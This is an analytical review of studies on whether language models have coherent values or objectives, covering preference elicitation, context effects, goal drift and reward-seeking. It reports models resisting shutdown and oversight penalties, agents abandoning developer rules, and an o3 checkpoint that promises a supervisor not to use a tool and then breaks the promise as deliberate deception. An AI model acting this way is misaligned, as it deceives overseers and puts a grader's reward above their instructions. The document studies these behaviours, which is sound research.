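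Larger models also contradicted themselves less. A model choosing at random would form a cycle, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

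They also derived exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good. The fitted curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This result is alarming, but they only asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They didn't make clear that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so a model could reasonably have read the question as a choice between two pieces of news. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) compares how much AI models value particular people, companies, countries and Pokémon.

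Small changes to the prompt had little effect on the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them and relabelled the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. They also stayed stable when the question followed a long software-engineering task. This last check comes closest to changing the context, but the question was unrelated to the software, so the model could answer it without considering the task.

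The method averages a model's answers over both orders of the options, which hides a possible heuristic. Even large models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome has that label. Averaging turns this into a 50–50 split, which the method counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models really are expressing indifference, because averaging makes the utilities predict held-out answers much better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if a habit of picking "A" were masking a weak preference. Under both explanations, picking "A" when the options are close is a context-bound response, and the method removes it before measuring coherence.

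### Shared knowledge and trained answers

Like the maze agents, a language model could rank outcomes consistently without having an objective. It could have learned from human writing that people generally prefer a cure for a disease to a free kayak, and a free kayak to an asteroid impact. A model that answered from this knowledge would produce few cycles, and larger models would produce fewer because they know more.

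One of Mazeika and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. As models grow, their utilities become more similar to those of other developers' models, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. This convergence doesn't rule out separate objectives, since the training data could have shaped them in the same way, but it means we can explain much of the coherence without them.

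Developers also train assistants to give particular answers on sensitive subjects. The larger models in the study strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. Either a general ranking of outcomes or a learned response to that subject could produce the same answers.

Low rates of contradiction are weak evidence for a unified objective, because a model that draws its answers from common knowledge could also be consistent. If low rates have a probability of 0.9 under a unified objective and 0.7 under common knowledge, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. A more useful test would fit one preference scale to the model's own choices and another to its answers about which outcome *most people* would prefer. If the two scales matched, knowledge of human preferences could explain the model's choices. If they differed consistently, that knowledge would not fully explain the choices,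 and an objective might account for the difference.

### The same choices inside five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of context in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made each choice either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script. Each writing prompt named the task, gave the two options and told the model to reason within the task before choosing.

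In their first experiment, they asked models which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes", cooler people or a higher life expectancy, using 15 countries and six traits. For each model and trait, they compared every pair of contexts. Of the 300 comparisons, 37 per cent showed a significant difference, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance at their threshold. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive to context, with significant differences in 15 of its 60 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33.

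They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and different values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Temperature therefore had no more effect than expected by chance. The figure for wording is less certain because it comes from only 30 comparisons, and the true rate could be as high as a quarter. Even so, ordinary sensitivity to phrasing would not easily explain the effect of context.

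The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. The ordering was largely the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. When each outcome's rank was compared between two contexts, 22 per cent of the comparisons showed a significant change, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50. The share of outcomes that changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts was higher, at 61 per cent, because each outcome had ten pairs in which to show a change.

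Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, which they defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure compares the two most extreme contexts, so it overstates the usual change. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

These ratios also depend on where zero is set, and Trhlik and colleagues set it at the utility of "no change" in every context. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 3 and a sum of money has a utility of 1, a ratio of 3. If the only effect of writing a Reddit post is to make "no change" less attractive by 0.5, the utilities become 3.5 and 1.5 and the ratio falls to 2.3, even though the gap between the life and the money is still 2. The comparisons with wording and temperature used the country rankings, so we can't use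 them to judge how much exchange rates vary when the context stays the same. I am therefore wary of treating 2.47 as the size of a change in values.

Some changes of context reversed a ranking. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death, for deaths in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other contexts.

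### Changed preferences or a borrowed voice

Such a reversal is evidence against a unified objective only if the model is expressing its own preference each time. A ghostwriter can argue for different things in a school essay and a vlog without changing their mind. Similarly, a model whose single objective is to write what the user wants should make different choices in different writing tasks.

Trhlik and colleagues included the vlog partly because it makes the model speak as the user. They acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers users expect, and note that context matters in either case. That is true for auditing a model's output, but testing whether the model has one objective requires separating the two.

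Language models can adopt other people's rankings. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was one of several American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Those prompts named a person to imitate, whereas a request for a news article only implies a kind of author.

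Two details of the writing study support the voice explanation. First, the plain question differed from the writing tasks more than they usually differed from each other. When one context was the plain question, 22 to 34 per cent of utility comparisons were significant, compared with 12 to 24 per cent when both were writing tasks. Second, context also changed answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of countries by life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, and a change in the model's values is unlikely to explain that. Across all five models, 31 per cent of comparisons on the two more objective traits were significant, not far below the 40 per cent for subjective ones.

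The size of the shifts suggests the opposite. Context moved the average gap between richer "Global North" and poorer "Global South" countries by 1.9 places on subjective traits and only 0.4 on objective ones. So something beyond general disruption affects the subjective answers, but it could still be the voice the models adopt in each context. All five models favoured the Global South more than usual in vlogs, which might happen if they had all learned how vloggers talk about travel.

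The study is strong evidence that a model's preference ranking in one context may not hold in another. It is much weaker evidence that the model has several goals whose weights change with context, because a single objective of writing suitable text would produce most of the same shifts.

### Stated principles and concrete choices

The same problem affects comparisons between a model's stated preferences (the general principles it endorses) and its revealed preferences (its choices in particular scenarios). *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the two using 23 general questions and several scenarios for each. The probability that a model followed a principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

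However, one of Gu and colleagues' general questions asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario begins "You are Peter" and asks which of two women the model likes. A model can consistently believe one thing about people in general and write something else for Peter. They also ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a car should swerve into one or two people to spare five. This comparison is fairer because the subject stays the same, though a model could consistently accept one death but not two.

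*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses a cleaner manipulation, keeping an everyday dilemma the same and adding only a statement of the values behind each action. Larger models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families typically changed their choices less often than smaller ones when they saw this statement. Alignment training also generally made choices more consistent, except in one Llama model. This consistency could mean that the models were already weighing those values, or that training had taught them which action to recommend.

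### Dollar judgements that no single scale reproduces

Researchers can test consistency by changing the form of a question but not the voice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

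Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $450. Flight A would leave the person $100 better off and flight B $50 better off, so flight B would have to be $50 cheaper for the two to be equally good. If the model answers that the price cut needed is $20, no single set of values for the flights can reproduce all three answers.

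Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and tested whether any set of values could fit the average answers. They assumed that utility is an item's value minus its price but did not otherwise restrict the values. Five models failed in all nine groups of questions, which covered flights, apartments and hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four, but its errors were among the largest, so its answers were probably noisier rather than more consistent.

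With the best-fitting values, the average error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Most of these errors didn't change which option ranked higher. Each model clearly favoured opposite options under the two forms of question in between one and six of 48 comparisons.

This shows that a consistent order doesn't guarantee consistent amounts, which is another reason to distrust exchange rates. The result is weak evidence about the models' own objectives, because the models were estimating what someone else would pay. A model with the single objective of helping that person could still estimate badly. People's answers also depend on how a question is framed, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison.

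### Trade-offs about shutdown and oversight

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game with consequences for themselves. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximize points. In five versions, the prompt also warns that picking 3 will bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. A sixth version instead offers free time for picking 2. They tested eight models on all six versions, for 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each severity.

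Severity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 combinations, but Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five as meaningfully coherent. They classed 17 combinations as "weak" trade-offs and 26 as having no trade-off. They take the rarity of coherent cases as evidence that current models lack unified preferences.

These categories are misleading. All 17 "weak" combinations were also among the 22 with "unstable" transitions, and several were not weak in the ordinary sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from always picking 3 to never picking it as the severity of shutdown varied. A combination counted as coherent only if the share of 3s never moved in the wrong direction from one severity to the next. Sampling noise makes this hard to satisfy. If the true shares at two neighbouring severities are 60 and 55 per cent, samples of 50 will have them in the wrong order more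 than a quarter of the time.

The 26 combinations with no trade-off are not evidence against a unified objective either, because a model that followed the instruction to maximize points would always pick 3 and show no trade-off. The only smooth trade-off was in Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to losing capabilities, and that prompt mistakenly described the severity scale in terms of shutdown time.

Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point whenever the chance of deletion was above zero, but ignored most other penalties. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a specialized trigger. The same choices could equally come from a fixed ranking in which deletion is much worse than losing a point and the other penalties don't matter. The model picked 3 and took the extra point when the prompt mentioned deletion but set its probability to zero, so it wasn't responding to the word alone.

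The researchers also told models that this was the final round, to check whether they were avoiding penalties only to earn more points later. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect of severity changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and this version used a fifth as many answers, which could explain the loss of significance.

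### What a fair test across contexts would hold fixed

A fair test would change the task while keeping the outcomes, the consequences of each choice and the identity of the chooser the same. Every prompt should state that choosing one outcome prevents the other. The answer format should also stay the same, and each pair of options should be presented in both orders.

To separate a model's preferences from the voice it is writing in, the tester could ask it, within each task, which outcome the article or script should favour and, separately, which outcome the model itself would bring about if the choice were real and had no effect on the text.

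| Account | What the text should favour | What the model would bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Unified objective, with a borrowed voice | Changes with the task | Stays the same |
| Context-weighted goals | Changes with the task | Changes predictably with the task |
| Context-bound heuristics | Changes with the task | Changes with incidental cues, such as wording |

A tester could repeat every question within each context, with several paraphrases, to measure how much the utilities vary when the task stays the same. Factual questions would show how much the task disrupts answers that don't depend on preferences. The tester could then compare how well three statistical models predict preferences in tasks left out of the fitting. The first would use one utility scale for all the contexts, the second a separate scale for each, and the third a small set of goals with weights that depend on the task.

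A model could give a stable answer to the second question because it was trained to give that answer. Developers have probably trained models on what to say about shutdown, so the test should also include unfamiliar trade-offs with no standard answer.

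## Whether a model's stated preferences guide what it does

Someone who would rather save pandas than cockroaches should work at least a little harder for a panda charity. Similarly, if a language model's elicited preferences belong to a unified objective, they should affect how well it does a task and what it agrees to help with, as well as its answers to "A or B?" questions. If the preferences only summarize learned answers to such questions, they needn't affect anything else. A tester can check this by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of doing it well.

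### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. They then fitted a utility scale to each model's choices in each area, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The scales correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and the worst scale predicted 88.9 per cent, so the models had coherent preferences by the usual standard.

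Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries from prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

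Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the sponsor's promise. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. If preferences had no effect, the entry written for the preferred outcome should win half the time, not counting ties.

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. Writing produced for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), a lead equal to only about 1 in 100 of all comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman also examined the 28 combinations of model and task separately, and the preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the writing in any of them.

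### Why the null result is informative

A badly designed experiment would also give a result near 50 per cent. The models might be unable to write any better, the judges might not notice better writing, or the models might ignore the sponsor's promise. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same kinds of writing and the same judging procedure.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
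|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The appeal for effort told the model how important the work was and asked for its best. The prompts with and without the appeal both promised money for a children's hospital, so the cause couldn't explain the difference. The appeal clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. It also made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

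The harmful causes included research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these causes, but after Zhou and Ackerman excluded the refusals, the remaining entries were still worse than those written for no cause. So the models were processing the sponsor's promise, and it could affect their writing.

These controls also indicate how large an effect the experiment could have missed. The appeal raised the win rate to 26.8 points above 50%, while the interval for preferred outcomes reaches only 3.6 points above 50%. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an effect more than about an eighth as large as the appeal's, but a smaller effect remains possible.

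A null result can be nearly uninformative without a control showing that the test can detect a change in effort. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent when offered nothing. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same project, reports that a strongly worded appeal for effort didn't improve scores there either, so the test was unlikely to show an effect of preferences even if they changed how hard the models tried.

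A wider gap in utility didn't reliably make the preferred outcome win more often. It won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gap, but the post attributes this to political policies. Compared with when no outcome was stated, the models appeared to write worse for policies they ranked low and no better for policies they ranked high. Harmful causes had a similar effect. Developers train models to avoid helping with certain things, and this learned reluctance could make the writing worse even if the models have no general ranking of outcomes.

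### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

A model's stated preferences predict some of its other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked each model to compare 72 possible recipients of donations, and ranked the recipients by its answers. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two recipients to give it to. The rankings based on this advice correlated with the original rankings at 0.94 to 0.98.

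This is weaker evidence of motivation than it looks, because the two questions are so similar. The first was about which recipient had the most positive impact on the world, so a model could answer both from common knowledge about charities.

The models also refused more often to give donation advice when it involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Refusing is closer to an action than naming a favourite is, but low-ranked recipients may be more controversial, and a learned habit of staying neutral on controversial subjects could produce this pattern. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation. In three of the five models, 27 to 30 per cent of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients appealed to neutrality, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the highest-ranked quarter.

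The results for task performance were mixed. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no reading questions and told them that the user would donate the prize for a correct answer to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. They found no significant effect on longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, but warn they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

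The researchers think their results probably reflect associations learned from the training data rather than pursuit of a goal. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study can't rule out that a model would act on its preferences after deliberating.

### Preferences between tasks

Some evidence appears to contradict Zhou and Ackerman. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated positively with performance, at 0.33 to 0.41 on average, and the models tended to choose tasks they had rated highly.

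These comparisons change the task as well as the outcome of doing it well. One low-rated task was to count from one to a billion, which no model could complete in a reply. The forum post argues that a model's rating of a task may partly be a forecast of how well the model will do. If so, ratings would correlate with performance even if motivation had no effect on performance.

Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence to the prompt. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reliably reduced its effort, but the added sentence included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. Offering $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task but had mixed effects on how well they did it.

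Preferences between tasks can still guide real choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out whichever task they chose. The models chose the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. However, all 20 had similar preferences, which shared training data could again explain. A model could also consistently prefer to do less tedious work without having any ranking of other outcomes.

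Choices in games provide a further check. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from dedicated preference questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both estimates were higher from the questions than from the games. If a single set of preferences guided both the answers and the moves, the estimates should have been similar, unless the models misunderstood the games or played them badly.

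### Disbelief, full effort and equal effort

Defenders of the elicited rankings could accept Zhou and Ackerman's result and still argue that the rankings reflect real objectives. One commenter on the forum post suggested that the models can probably tell that the sponsor is fictional. The post's answer is that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. This shows that the models registered the promise, but not that they believed it, because a trained aversion to bioweapons could affect the writing even when the scenario is obviously fictional.

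The models' written reasoning is better evidence on this point. When the researchers let the models reason before writing essays, preferred outcomes still had no effect. The post reports that the reasoning rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. Disbelief therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result, although models may not write down every doubt.

For most combinations of model and task, the appeal for effort produced better writing, so the models had not already been doing their best. A model already doing its best could care about the outcomes and still have a win rate of 50 per cent. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving a life, so a model that valued every life at least a little and had no reason to limit its effort would write as well as it could for both outcomes. The prospect of saving 1,000 people also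 produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

The controls don't address the objection that developers train models to give equal effort whatever the cause. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences. Suppose a model's single objective were to do what the user asks, within limits on harm. It would write better when the user appealed for effort, worse for a bioweapons programme, and equally well for pandas and cockroaches, which is roughly what Zhou and Ackerman found. A model that pursued only a high grade would also have no reason to write better for pandas than for cockroaches.

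A win rate this close to 50 per cent can be evidence against one unified objective but not another. Suppose its probability is 0.1 if the elicited ranking is the model's unified objective, and 0.8 if the ranking is only a set of learned answers. The result then favours learned answers by 8 to 1. But if the model's unified objective is to help the user, the probability might also be 0.8, and the result wouldn't distinguish that objective from a collection of heuristics.

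Slama and colleagues propose testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If a model with little of this training wrote better for outcomes it preferred, and the effect faded as training continued, the training would plausibly be suppressing the influence of the model's preferences. If preferred outcomes had no effect at any stage, the elicited ranking probably never motivated the model's work.

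### Keeping a goal under pressure

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps its goal during a long task. Researchers usually state the goal in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and then expose the agent to arguments for a competing goal. They call a departure from the stated goal *goal drift*.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced a version in which the agent manages a stock portfolio and must either maximize profits or minimize carbon emissions. All four models they tested drifted to some degree. The researchers note that they studied only goals given in the prompt, not goals acquired in training. A model can keep a prompted goal by following instructions, so keeping it is little evidence of a learned objective.

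Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. When told to maximize profits, nearly all of them did so for 30 steps despite messages about environmental damage, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal across the trading experiments. Most models recovered much better in a second setting, where they chose the order of patients in an emergency room.

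Copying earlier actions could explain both the drift and some of the persistence. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt partway through but left the model's earlier trades in its context. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Someone who saw only those trades might conclude that the models had a firm objective, when they may just have been continuing a pattern.

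A learned goal can show up as a model abandoning one rule more readily than the opposite rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then added code comments arguing against it. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth of 12 steps. When the rule favoured security, comments urging speed had little effect. Since the prompt supplied the rule both times, the difference suggests that training had left the model with a preference for security. The comments may also explain some of the difference, because a warning about a security risk is arguably a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about slow code.

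GPT-5 mini's preference for privacy also depended on the code comments. When the model was told to export users' personal data without anonymizing it, it almost always complied if the code contained no objections, but disobeyed in nearly every case once comments raised privacy concerns. A fixed ranking that put privacy above the developer's instructions should have led it to disobey in both conditions. Context-weighted goals or a learned response to privacy warnings would explain the change more easily. A unified objective could still explain it if the comments gave the model new information, as some did by warning of fines and legal trouble. To separate these explanations, a tester could state the legal risk in the system prompt in every run and vary only whether the comments mention privacy.

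## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Zhou and Ackerman's result does not rule out that a model's only objective is a good grade. To test for this, an experimenter can change what the model believes earns a good grade and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Psychologists use a similar test to tell whether a rat is pursuing a goal or following a habit.

### Rats and devalued food

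The test is called *outcome devaluation*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats that food, so the rat comes to dislike the food. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. If the rat presses less from the start, its pressing depended on the value of the food. If it presses as much as before, the lever is triggering a habit.

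No food arrives during the test because a rat that pressed and received food it disliked could learn from that to press less, even if its pressing had been pure habit. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, also controlled for the general effects of an aversion. Every rat earned one food by pressing and received another for free, either on separate days or alternately within each session. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the earned food and others to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must have come from the link between pressing and the earned food.

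Longer training can remove this effect. In experiments Adams published the following year, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued.

If devaluing a reward changes an action, that is evidence against a fixed response, but only for the action tested. A rat that presses a lever to get food could still turn left in a maze out of habit.

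### Replacing the food with a grader

Developers often train language models by having an automated grader score their outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. A model trained this way may become *reward-seeking*, meaning it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

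Under the researchers' definition, a model is reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. A model could earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition, for example by writing tidy code out of habit because tidy code scored well in training.

As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer will produce the same outputs. The CoinRun agents posed the same problem, which Langosco and colleagues partly solved by moving the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the model believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used the following method:

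1. Write one description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. Write another in which users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Have a language model turn each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and blog posts.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict the text of both sets of documents.
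4. Fine-tune a second copy on matching documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

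R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If R is 70 per cent in the first copy and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users should have a negative gap, and one with a fixed coding habit should have a gap of about zero.

A strong effect can look small in percentage points when a model nearly always uses one style. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually report the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Rates of 70 and 30 per cent differ by 1.7 in log-odds, and so do rates of 98 and 90 per cent.

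Outcome devaluation changes how much the rat values the food, while the documents change which action the model expects to earn reward. But a fixed response should persist after either change, and the programming tasks provide no reward that could teach the model a new style.

### Why the documents describe two parties

At first, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in the documents. Models they had trained to please a known party changed their coding style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

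The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents about a fictional European Union law requiring list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. In the same way, a model whose objective is to please users might infer their preferences from the grader's. Reading about comprehensions could also make a model more likely to use them without any such inference.

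Giving users and the grader opposite preferences largely solves both problems. The model can't assume that users share the grader's preference if it has learned that they have the opposite one, and the training text for both copies mentions both styles equally often.

### Coding style during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model. They came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

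They tested three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. Besides the grader and users, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because there is little reason for it to affect how a model codes. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to cover every pair of parties.

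Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

For each pair that included the grader, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew. For the other pairs, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98. These figures account for chance variation in the models' answers, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. Each average depends on only six fine-tuned models per checkpoint. The only check on repeated runs used a smaller model and an earlier version of the method. Its five runs differed by at most 6 percentage points, but any two shared more than 80 per cent of their documents.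 The increase is probably real, but 1.000 overstates the certainty.

The results also varied between tasks. On short Python problems, the gap between the grader and every other party almost certainly grew. On longer programming exercises, the probability that it grew was between 0.60 and 0.81. On a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

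An alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at recalling the documents. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while working. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning recalled a party's preference correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pair. However, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses in each of the ten tasks they had added to their original four, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual sample. Reasoning about the grader more often may also be part of becoming reward-seeking, so controlling for it could remove some of the effect they wanted to measure.

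A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, gave a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints shifted towards the grader, but the gap didn't grow during training and often shrank. The researchers had some good reasons to distrust this version. Models often ignored the stated preferences unless told to consider them and sometimes recognized the conflict as a test, and the late checkpoint was generally worse at following prompt instructions. But the researchers also distrusted this version because it didn't show the increase they expected. Using that as evidence for the increase would be circular, so the claim that reward-seeking grew depends mainly on the document method.

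If the increase is real, training had the opposite effect on o3 from the one Adams found in rats. This might be because the rats repeated one action in one setting, where a habit works well, while o3 trained on many kinds of task. If Hubinger and colleagues' argument about search is right, that variety should favour a general strategy. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, since it could earn a high score on nearly all of the tasks.

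### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

Choosing between quotation marks has no moral significance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, a model needed a restricted editing tool to finish a program, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy broke its promise over about 300 attempts per copy.

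| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were roughly twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded completion as when it believed the opposite. The late checkpoint's odds were nearly 70 times as high. In a second test, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

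The late checkpoint's responses sometimes spelled out the conflict. In one that the researchers chose as an illustration, the model noted that the leadership treated deception as a failure, but concluded that the grader's tests would fail unless it used the tool. It decided to make the promise and break it, and called this plan "explicit deception".

Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so those documents didn't make it more dishonest. Nearly all of the gap came from the other copy, which became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that graders care mostly about working code, in which case documents confirming this would change little.

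In the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. This is odd for the copy that learned the grader rewards completion at all costs, so the fine-tuning evidently did more than change beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents made honesty more salient, since both sets discussed it at length.

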